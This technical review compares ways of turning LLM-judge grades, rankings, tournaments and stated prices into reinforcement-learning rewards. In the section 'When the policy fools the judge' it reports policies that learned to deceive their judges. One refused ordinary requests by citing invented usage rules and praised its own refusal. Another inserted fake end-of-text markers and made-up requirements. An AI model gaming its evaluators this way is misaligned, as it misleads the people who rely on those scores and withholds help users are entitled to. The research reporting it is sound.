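Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged, so choices determine only the ratio of rewards to temperature. Suppose a careful judge and a careless one agree on how good each of three responses is. The careful judge prefers A to B and B to C 88% of the time, and the careless one 73% of the time. The fitted reward gap between adjacent responses is 2 for the careful judge and 1 for the careless one. GRPO would compute the same advantages from both, because it divides by the standard deviation. But if a single judge is careful on mathematics and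 careless on essays, Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, would give the mathematics prompts twice the weight for the same differences in quality.

As with Thurstone's method, a judge that always gives the same answer shows only the order of the items, because a win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds. Large gaps are hard to estimate even when the judge is less consistent. In 20 comparisons, the estimated gap is 2.2 for 18 wins, 2.9 for 19 wins, and infinite for 20 wins.

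Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. A scoring model must therefore infer the win rate from choices between similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero and are comparable only when chains of comparisons link the responses. If annotators compare essays with essays and programs with programs, but never an essay with a program, their choices do not determine how the rewards for essays relate to those for programs.

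### Easy to see, or important?

Whitfill and Slocum mainly object that people can choose consistently for a trivial reason. In one example, two responses differ only by an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. The better response wins nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

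Defenders of the model can reply that choices are usually more consistent when the improvement is larger. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5's choices matched reference scores in 66.3% of pairs when the scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

A better defence is that the model can also use indirect comparisons. In the earlier example of two essays that differ by one spelling mistake, the clean copy won 99% of the time, which put the copies 4.6 apart. Suppose we also compare both copies with an unrelated essay, and the clean copy beats it 62% of the time and the misspelled one 60%. These indirect comparisons put the copies only 0.08 apart. If the safe medical response beats an unrelated response 90% of the time and the dangerous one beats it 10% of the time, the two responses are 4.4 apart, so comparisons with varied opponents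 can distinguish the medical improvement from the spelling correction.

The essay example also shows how to test the model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry rewards can fit a set of log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds around every closed loop sum to zero. Going from the clean copy to the misspelled one, then to the unrelated essay and back to the clean copy gives 4.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 4.5, so no rewards can reproduce all three win rates. Developers can still fit the model to such data, but the paper shows that the fitted rewards can rank responses differently from a judge who considers them carefully.

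Passing the test is not enough either, because a judge that consistently prefers familiar formats or short answers can produce log-odds that fit perfectly. The rewards will then include that preference.

Choices alone also leave the errors uncertain. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper on noisy choice, lists several possible sources: people may misperceive the options, their tastes may fluctuate, or different people may want different things. Researchers can calculate values by making assumptions about these errors, but they can't observe the errors directly. In one dataset the paper cites, researchers favoured different theories of how people value risk depending on whether they let the size of the errors vary. The paper proposes using response times, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better.

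The defence therefore works if the judge's errors are about the same size in every comparison and the opponents are varied. Responses sampled from one policy for one prompt may share much of their wording, which makes both conditions harder to meet.

### Win rates depend on the competitors

Some training methods skip the Bradley-Terry model and use each response's win rate within its group as the reward. This avoids infinite gaps, but makes the reward depend on the other responses in the group.

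Suppose a judge consistently ranks A above B and B above C. A beats both of the others, B beats one and C beats none, so their win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0. Now add two responses that are better than C but worse than B:

| Response | Win rate in a group of three | GRPO advantage | Win rate in a group of five | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.22 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
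| First added response | | | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second added response | | | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| C | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −1.41 |

The gap between A and B falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither response has changed. Training neither encourages nor discourages B in the smaller group, but encourages it in the larger one. If the two extra responses had ranked between A and B instead, the gap would have risen to 0.75 and training would have discouraged B. The gap between two win rates depends on how many competitors rank between the two responses, so it reflects what the policy tends to write as well as how good the responses are.

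GRPO's processing can also make a grade depend on the group's mean. But adding other responses to the group doesn't change the difference between two grades, whereas it does change the difference between two win rates.

Counting wins also ignores how much a response wins or loses by. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) develops a method for learning from comparisons and notes that the method's update favours actions that win more often over actions with a higher average result. Suppose one style of answer deserves a 7 in 80% of cases and a 1 in the rest, while another always deserves a 6. The first style wins 80% of comparisons with the second but averages 5.8, so counting wins gives too little weight to rare, serious errors.

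When a judge ranks several responses together, replacing one can reverse the order of two others. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank sets of three responses, then replaced one response in each set. The other two swapped places in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the replaced response.

### When the choices form a circle

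A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No rewards can represent these choices, because $r_A$ would have to be larger than $r_B$, $r_B$ larger than $r_C$, and $r_C$ larger than $r_A$.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circles of preference (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions. For each of four sets of three language models, they had two judges compare the models' answers to each instruction, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a circle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, formed circles on 20.9% to 22.9%. Three coin tosses would produce a circle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was not much more consistent than chance.

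Choices can also be inconsistent without forming a circle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, the order is clear but the distances do not add up. Xu and colleagues measured this by predicting each win rate from the other two with the Bradley-Terry model. The average discrepancy was about twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo.

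When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models with one another, averaging its preferences over instructions removed the circles. But the ranking of the models still changed with the baseline opponent, for example when Claude 3 Opus replaced Llama 3 70B. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a full tournament raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. A training algorithm cannot average over instructions in this way, because it reinforces particular responses on each prompt.

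Larger models appear to be more consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found fewer circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, as the models grew. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to thousands of such choices and checked whether the fitted values rose with the number of people or animals saved. The average rank correlation was 0.9998, which is excellent evidence that the values are in the right order but does not test the spacing between them.

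Some circles may reflect real trade-offs. A judge could prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its safety. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that can represent this. In its simplest form, each response has an angle $\theta$ on a circle, and the score for A against B is

$$s(A,B) = \sin(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

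If C, B and A lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that score to a 70% chance of winning each comparison. The full model combines several such circles to capture different aspects of quality.

To train a policy, Umer and colleagues average each response's scores against the others in its group. In this example, each response has one score of 0.87 and one of −0.87, so all three averages are zero and training favours none of them, which is reasonable when the preferences form a perfect circle. But the update still needs one number per response, so even with a preference model, someone must decide how large each number should be.

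### The same judge, asked both ways

Several experiments have compared pointwise and pairwise judging. Tripathi and colleagues tested how easily irrelevant style affects each method. Four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering without changing its content, and asked the judges again.

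In a second test, the responses had to follow three formatting instructions that a program could check. When both responses followed all three, the right verdict was a tie.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* used LunarLander, a simple simulator in which a program tries to land a spacecraft. Two Gemini models read 2,046 descriptions of what happened after various points in a flight. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, and ranked all the descriptions from the same point. The correct order was known from the simulator's own rewards.

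Landesberg used GPT-5 to choose between answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, first by grading them from 0 to 100 and then by comparing them. Landesberg measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that GPT-5 achieved. Always choosing the best answer would give 100%.

| Test | Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues: verdict changes after a stylistic edit | four open models | 9% | 35% |
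| Tripathi and colleagues: ties between equally good responses | four open models | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| *Ordinal Credit Assignment*: correct order, ties counted as half | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| *Ordinal Credit Assignment*: correct order, ties counted as half | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% |
| Landesberg: recovery with two responses | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Landesberg: recovery with four responses | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |
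| Landesberg: recovery with four responses | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |

Ties explain much of this pattern. A judge that gave every response a 4 would never change its verdict after a stylistic edit, so some of the stability of pointwise grades could be insensitivity. Tripathi and colleagues partly ruled this out by making worse responses more assertive. Pairwise judges then chose the better response much less often, especially when the worse one broke only one or two of the three instructions, while pointwise accuracy barely changed.

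When responses differ, tied scores lose information. Flash-Lite's scores tied in 47% of the LunarLander pairs. Since a tie counts as half correct, the scores must have been right in about 63% of the remaining pairs, close to the judge's accuracy when it compared descriptions directly. The stronger model, Flash, was better at ranking but worse at scoring, because it gave almost half of the descriptions a 0 or a 9.

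Some of the judges' apparent errors came from a simulator rule that their instructions did not mention. The simulator withholds the landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly, even if the spacecraft is already standing on the pad.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades on its scale from 0 to 100, and 59.8% of Landesberg's pairs tied. When GPT-5 directly compared the responses in tied pairs whose reference scores differed, it nearly always chose a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Direct comparison evidently picked up differences that the grades did not reflect. The overall recovery figures for pairs are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs contained a deliberately bad response.

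With four responses per prompt, pointwise grades did better than pairwise comparisons, even though the judge compared all six pairs and used at least twice as many tokens to do so. These tests covered only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. GPT-5's grades recovered far more here than the 21.0% they recovered with four responses in Landesberg's main study, so the tests must differ in other ways too.

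Averaging five grades per response also reduced ties for first place, from 99% to 29% on 500 prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Pointwise grades can also agree closely with scales built from comparisons. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), grades from Qwen2.5-72B had a rank correlation of 0.91 with Bradley-Terry scores from human comparisons. Direct grades from human experts had a correlation of 0.85 with the same scores. These correlations cover a whole collection of texts, but a training group contains only responses to one prompt, which are harder to tell apart.

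A judge's grades and comparisons sometimes contradict each other. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with rewards for giving consistent verdicts in both formats. Leaving out that stage of training lowered agreement with the reference verdicts by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three tests. Consistent verdicts make the order of the grades more trustworthy, but not the spacing between them.

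All these experiments measure whether a judge puts responses in the right order. They give developers a reason to prefer comparisons when small differences matter and grades when style might distract the judge. In pairwise comparisons, judges often picked a winner between equally good responses, which is also relevant to Whitfill and Slocum's objection. If a judge consistently picks the more assertive of two equally good responses, the Bradley-Terry model gives them very different scores.

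### Slightly better or much better

Annotators can also state how much better one response is than another. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public preference datasets, they choose one of seven ratings from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better).

Developers have often converted stated strengths of preference into numbers by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tested required gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, for four levels of preference from strongest to weakest. Another method gives a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one in training. In both cases, developers choose the spacing in advance, as designers do when they set checklist weights.

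Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the spacing from the answers instead. Their method works like the graded response model, but it applies the thresholds to the gap between two rewards. For positive answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B by at least level $k$ is

$$P(\text{level} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B - \zeta_k)}}$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold for that level. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. With a reward gap of 2, the annotator gives at least the first answer 82% of the time, at least the second 62% of the time, and the third 27% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to fit the answers in the dataset.

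Graded answers show which preference gaps are larger, which simple choices do not. If A is significantly better than B, and C is only slightly better than D, the first gap is larger than the second. Measurement theorists build interval scales from such comparisons, although seven possible answers sort the gaps only coarsely.

The unit still comes from inconsistency in the judgments. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some set of rewards and thresholds puts every training example in its correct category, multiplying them all by a number greater than one always improves the fit. No finite scale is therefore best, and the same is true for a judge that always makes the same choice. They solve this by penalizing large thresholds, so the strength of the penalty helps determine the unit.

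They trained scoring models from three base models on both datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their main version, which uses the same thresholds for "better" and "worse", had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons with five alternatives. On 448 unseen HelpSteer2 examples, it predicted the exact level in 29.7% of cases and came within one level in 72.5%. Adding thresholds to older scoring models after training gave at most 16.1% exact predictions. The joint method therefore learned something about strength of preference, although it usually missed the exact level.

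Benchmark accuracy is a poor test of whether the stated strength of preference is right. Shifting every training label by one level left average accuracy on one benchmark between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. The benchmark checks only which response gets the higher reward, so it can miss large errors in the stated strength.

The main version ordered responses better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, making 282 ranking errors instead of 433. The average reward gap in those errors also fell by 87%, but this may partly reflect a smaller unit, since the penalty on thresholds holds down the whole scale.

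### What an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to choose the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to receive it instead of the other. A labeler who notices a spelling mistake every time may still value its correction at only a few cents.

The prices replace win rates in training. If $w$ is the price of improving response $y$ to $y'$, the scoring model tries to minimize

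$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

Prices give rewards an interval scale with a common unit across prompts if value is proportional to price. Whitfill and Slocum assume that it is, and they divide each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation to make them comparable. Like GRPO's division, this also removes any real difference in how much the labelers care.

Five labelers provided more than 25,000 prices for responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that stating a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. In one example with a high price, 6.34, the worse response was an error message. In another with a low price, 0.13, both responses answered the question, but one was more formal and informative.

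Whitfill and Slocum compared these prices with rewards from ordinary preference training. A model trained on prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The prices therefore contain more than noise, though a model trained to predict prices has an obvious advantage here. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong because the prices do not follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weak, since the model's logistic curve describes how choices between the same two responses vary, not how improvements vary across a dataset.

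Their three training experiments compared DPO, which uses only the choices, with a version called CDPO that uses the prices or other measured gaps.

The first experiment tested trade-offs between prompts. Two policies differed on only three prompts, and a labeler judged the responses to each prompt before saying which policy was better overall. Each method then assigned weights to the two policies. In 90.3% of 401 cases, CDPO gave more weight to a policy that the labeler considered at least as good as the other, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% for CDPO and 33.3% for DPO. Counting wins was therefore usually enough, but prices helped when it was not. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so CDPO's advantage may be inflated.

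The second experiment replaced people with a scoring model and treated its rewards as the true ones. CDPO received the exact reward gap for each pair, while DPO received only which response scored higher. A seven-billion-parameter model reached a 50% higher average reward with CDPO than with DPO, and it did better after 2,000 steps of CDPO than after 14,000 of DPO. This shows how useful correct gaps would be, but the experiment did not test whether people can supply them.

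The third experiment used the real prices, and most of the gains were small:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

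CDPO did better on the pairs that labelers had priced highly and worse on style, as its designers intended. But the importance weights came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rated each difference from 1 to 10, so the importance-weighted row depends on the kind of grade that prices were supposed to replace. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a tenth of the penalty, the price-weighted figures were 47.2% for DPO and 75.6% for CDPO. With 2.5 times the penalty, they were 22.8% and 28.2%.

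The labelers never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual payments did not differ much, but it did not concern chatbot answers. Only one labeler priced each training example, and agreement on a small shared set was about 67%. The experiments also come from a single team.

A simple check would be to ask for the prices of moving from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, and see whether the first two add up to the third. Whitfill and Slocum do not report such a test. A language model judge could price thousands of improvements, but its prices would need testing as much as its grades do, and the same check would work.

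## Controlled training runs: grades, ranks, thresholds and tournaments

An experimenter could test whether spacing matters in practice by training copies of one model on the same grades, keeping the grades in order and changing only the gaps between them. If the trained models turned out equally good, the spacing would hardly matter. None of the comparisons below does exactly this with a judge's rubric grades. They change how judgements are converted into rewards, but they usually change something else too, such as the size of the update or what the judge can see.

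### Ranks instead of rewards

*GOPO* keeps only the order of the rewards. If a response has rank $\rho_i$ in a group of $G$, where 1 is the best, its advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, neighbouring responses are 0.57 apart. The rest of the GRPO update stays the same.

The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarize forum posts and hold conversations. The rewards came from scoring models trained on preferences, not from a judge's rubric grades. GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO policies at the same training step on five criteria, and the response that won the majority of them won the comparison. The table shows how often GOPO won, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

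| Policy | Summaries, whole run | Summaries, end of run | Conversations, whole run | Conversations, end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

The lead is small, but it appears in every column. GOPO also needed only about half as many steps to reach GRPO's best average reward on held-out prompts. That is odd at first sight, because GOPO ignores the sizes of the rewards, and GRPO uses them. Perhaps the sizes were misleading. But GOPO also takes larger steps. The average squared advantage under GRPO is always 1, while under GOPO it is

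$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight this comes to 1.71, so a typical advantage is 1.31 times as large as under GRPO. Larger advantages also make the penalty for drifting from the reference policy relatively weaker. The paper reports that GOPO policies drift faster and links this to their faster progress. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps favours the one that moves further in each step. The stopping rule does not correct for this, because training of the two larger models ended when the GOPO policy had drifted as far as the smallest model did in 500 steps, regardless of how far the GRPO policy had moved.

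Running ordinary GRPO with ranks as the rewards would separate the two explanations, because it would change the spacing of the advantages but not their average size. For the group with grades of 3, 6, 7 and 8, GRPO gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 on the ranks, compared with −1.60, 0, 0.53 and 1.07 on the grades. The rank-based advantages are exactly GOPO's divided by 1.31. *GOPO* does not include a run of GRPO on ranks.

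Anyone who applies the method to a judge's grades also needs a rule for ties. The paper gives none, and the decimals that scoring models return rarely tie. If a program broke ties arbitrarily, four responses that all received a 7 would get advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives tied responses their average rank. All four 7s then get an advantage of zero, and a group with grades of 2, 3, 3 and 5 gets −2, 0, 0 and 2, so relabelling 3 as 4 no longer changes the advantages.

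### Thresholds instead of one grade

ODRPO, the method of Patel and colleagues, adds up a separate GRPO advantage for each threshold (at least 2, at least 3, and so on). A threshold that every response reaches, or none does, contributes nothing. In the group with grades of 2, 3, 3 and 5, that leaves three thresholds:

| Grade | At least 3 | At least 4 | At least 5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
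| 2 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −2.89 |
| 3 (both responses) | 0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 4.04 |

Relabelling 3 as 4 changes the middle responses' advantages from −0.58 to 0.58 because they then also pass the "at least 4" threshold. ODRPO still depends on spacing because the distance between two grades determines how many thresholds lie between them. In this group, every threshold separates one response from the other three, so all the thresholds have the same standard deviation and ODRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by 2.52. The two methods' advantages differ by more than a constant factor only when the thresholds split the group in different proportions.

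Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO mainly to limit the damage from a noisy judge. Suppose five of eight responses deserve a 7 and three deserve an 8, but the judge mistakenly gives one of the 7s a 1. Without the mistake, GRPO and ODRPO both give each 7 an advantage of −0.77 and each 8 an advantage of 1.29. With it, GRPO gives the remaining 7s 0.17 and the 8s 0.63, while ODRPO gives them 1.49 and 3.56. ODRPO preserves the gap between a 7 and an 8, while GRPO shrinks it to less than a quarter of its size. But under both methods, the mistake makes training encourage the remaining 7s instead of discouraging them.

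In their main experiments, Patel and colleagues also weighted the thresholds. The Gini scheme gives more weight to thresholds that about half the group reaches. Gini-Median also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median grade. In the example with the mistaken 1, Gini-Median gives the remaining 7s an advantage of −0.85, so it does discourage them. Both schemes multiply each threshold's weight by $\sqrt{k}$, which is a new choice of spacing between grades. The step up to a 9 counts 1.5 times as much as the step up to a 4 if equal shares of the group reach both thresholds.

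The training runs used grades from 1 to 10, which Qwen3-30B assigned based on a fixed set of criteria. The table shows the average score on three tests of factual grounding, general helpfulness and instruction following.

| Policy and baseline method | Baseline | ODRPO with Gini | ODRPO with Gini-Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 46.9 | 47.5 (+1.2%) | 48.1 (+2.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 44.5 | 45.8 (+2.9%) | 46.0 (+3.3%) |
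| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 44.2 | 44.8 (+1.3%) | 44.9 (+1.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 43.8 | 44.8 (+2.4%) | 45.2 (+3.3%) |

All eight averages rose, but none by more than 1.5 points, and the scores have no error bars. Training reward also collapsed about 60% of the way through the GRPO run with the larger policy, so some of ODRPO's lead with that policy may reflect one unlucky run. ODRPO reached 47.8 with the same policy without weights, so the thresholds account for most of the gain.

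ODRPO's gains over MaxRL were larger than its gains over GRPO. MaxRL needs a reward with a meaningful zero, which grades from 1 to 10 lack. ODRPO gives MaxRL the kind of reward it was designed for by using thresholds, where an average of zero means that no response reached the threshold.

Another experiment supports the view that ODRPO does more than limit the judge's noise. Patel and colleagues reduced that noise by grading each response up to 32 times and using the most common grade. On the helpfulness test, MaxRL scored 53.2% with single grades and at best 54.6% with repeated ones. ODRPO with Gini-Median scored 57.2% with single grades and 59.8% with 32. Its lead grew from 4.0 points to at least 5.2, but it should have shrunk if ODRPO helped only by limiting noise.

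### Tournaments and win rates

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of reward than any other study discussed here. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, searched the web and wrote research reports. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each question, and Qwen2.5-72B judged groups of eight reports against them.

In a tournament, the program shuffles the eight reports and pairs them off. The judge picks a winner in each pair, and the winner earns a point and advances. After three rounds, one report remains. The program repeats the tournament up to eight times with new pairings, adds up the points, and rescales the totals so that the worst report gets 0 and the best gets 1. In a variant, the judge sees four reports at once and picks two winners.

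The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. The judge that supplied the training rewards also produced the scores in the first two columns. For the last column, Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, which was not used to train these policies.

| Reward | One epoch | Two epochs | One epoch, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | 32.1 | 14.1 |
| Overall grade, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
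| Overall grade, Dr. GRPO | 36.0 | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| Weighted sum of criterion grades, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| Weighted sum of criterion grades, Dr. GRPO | 37.0 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| Criterion grades standardized separately (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Pairwise win rate | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| Tournaments, lowest to highest | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 | 38.6–43.1 |

Some of these rows differ only in arithmetic. GRPO and Dr. GRPO used the same kind of overall grade, but GRPO led Dr. GRPO by 2.6 points after one epoch and trailed it by 5.3 after two. By then, the GRPO policy scored no better than the untrained model. Standardizing each criterion separately looked slightly harmful after one epoch and very helpful after two. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of these reversals.

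The tournament results were just as erratic. After two epochs of training with pairs, the score was 53.0 with two repeats, 47.8 with three and 55.0 with four. Extra repeats should only make the rewards less noisy, so it is hard to see why a third would lower the score by five points. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings but only one version of the pairwise method. After two epochs, the best setting scored 4.5 points higher than pairwise win rates, while the average of all ten was 1.2 points higher.

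Using one judge for training and testing favors policies that learn what that judge scores highly. With GRPO, the two best-known rewards changed order under the new judge. Summed criteria had beaten overall grades by 4.2 points after one epoch, but now trailed by 6.3. The tournament policies stayed ahead of every alternative. Tournaments also beat both kinds of grade with a smaller policy and with a different training judge. On a separate medical test, however, all the trained policies scored between 48.2 and 52.5, and the best tournament reward beat pairwise win rates by less than a point.

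Tournaments therefore seem to work better than grades for these reports, but the comparison does not show why. A judge that sees two reports together may notice differences that it misses when grading them separately. The methods also give formatting different relative weight. Every run added a reward of 0 or 1 for using the required format, but the tournament rewards always spanned the full range from 0 to 1, while the grades did not.

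Suppose three correctly formatted reports have grades of 6, 7 and 8, and a fourth has a grade of 7 but the wrong format. If the reward is the grade divided by 10, plus 1 for correct formatting, the rewards are 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 0.7. The formatting error causes most of the spread, so even the report with a 6 gets a positive advantage of 0.34. If the program first stretched the grades to run from 0 to 1, the rewards would be 1, 1.5, 2 and 0.5, and the report with a 6 would get an advantage of −0.45. Stretching wouldn't change GRPO's advantages if grades were the only reward, but here it changes which reports training encourages.

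Tournaments and win rates also space the responses differently. If the judge ranks eight reports consistently and the program runs many tournaments, each method gives these average rewards:

| True rank | Pairwise win rate | Tournament with pairs | Tournament with groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
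| 6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a tournament with pairs, the best report always wins, but the second best sometimes meets it in the first round and is eliminated without a win. This puts the top two much further apart in reward than any other neighbours, even if they are almost equally good. With groups of four, the top two get the same reward because both always advance. GRPO would encourage the top four reports under win rates but only the top three under either tournament. The tournaments' lead over win rates may come from this spacing as well as from better judgements.

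Comparisons also make training slower. In a group of eight, comparing every pair takes 28 calls to the judge, and running three tournaments takes 21. One epoch of training took 89 hours with all pairs, 68 hours with three tournaments and an average of 11 hours with grades.

### When the policy fools the judge

Better training scores can also come from a flaw in the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, then used those judges to train policies. Only some of the judges reasoned before answering. Pointwise judges graded each response from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Pairwise judges compared every pair of responses in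 a group, and the reward was a response's win rate. Pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware.

Grades and comparisons led to the same pattern. Policies trained with judges that answered without reasoning first earned rising ratings from those judges, but gpt-oss-120b eventually rated them lower. Policies trained with reasoning judges also earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the responses of the highest-rated policies, they found that these policies had learned to deceive judges.

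The policy trained on grades refused ordinary requests, cited invented usage rules that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. The policy trained on comparisons wrote fake end-of-text markers and made up extra requirements that its own answer met but a rival answer would not meet. This small model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts on Arena-Hard, a public test judged by GPT-4.1, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3.

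Such a judge puts responses in the wrong order, and respacing its grades cannot fix that. Standard accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. The pairwise judge that answered without reasoning first agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. Giving a pointwise judge detailed rubrics improved its agreement slightly but did not stop policies trained against it from exploiting it. The win rates for GOPO and the scores for tournaments also come from language model judges, so they could partly reflect responses that judges rate highly but that are no better.

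### Averaging several judges

Another approach is to combine grades from different judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical questions and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues with each of five judges, which read the rubric and then gave an overall grade. The resulting scores on HealthBench ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 without training. The difference between the best and worst judges was thus about half the gain from training with the best one.

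Their method, RaRE, combines two judges in two ways. It weights each judge by its confidence in the grade, and it ignores responses on which the judges disagree strongly. For each judge $j$, the program reads the probabilities of the grades 1 to 5 and calculates their average $E_j$ and variance $V_j$. The reward, before rescaling, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

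If the two grades differ by more than a cut-off, such as 30% of the range, the program replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. The response then has an advantage of zero.

| Judges | How the program combined their grades | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (best single judge) | | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | plain average | 0.307 |
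| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | plain average, disputed responses ignored | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | plain average, disputed responses ignored | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence, disputed responses ignored | 0.364 |

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, but RaRE stayed in first place when a model from another company regraded them.

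Weighting judges by confidence in this way requires more than an interval scale from each. The judges must also agree on what level of quality each grade represents. Suppose a strict judge gives two responses an average grade of 2 and a lenient judge gives both a 4. If the strict judge's variance is 0 on the first response and 1 on the second, and the lenient judge's is 1 on the first and 0 on the second, the rewards are 2.67 and 3.33. Training then favors the second response, although neither judge prefers it. A plain average would give both responses a 3.

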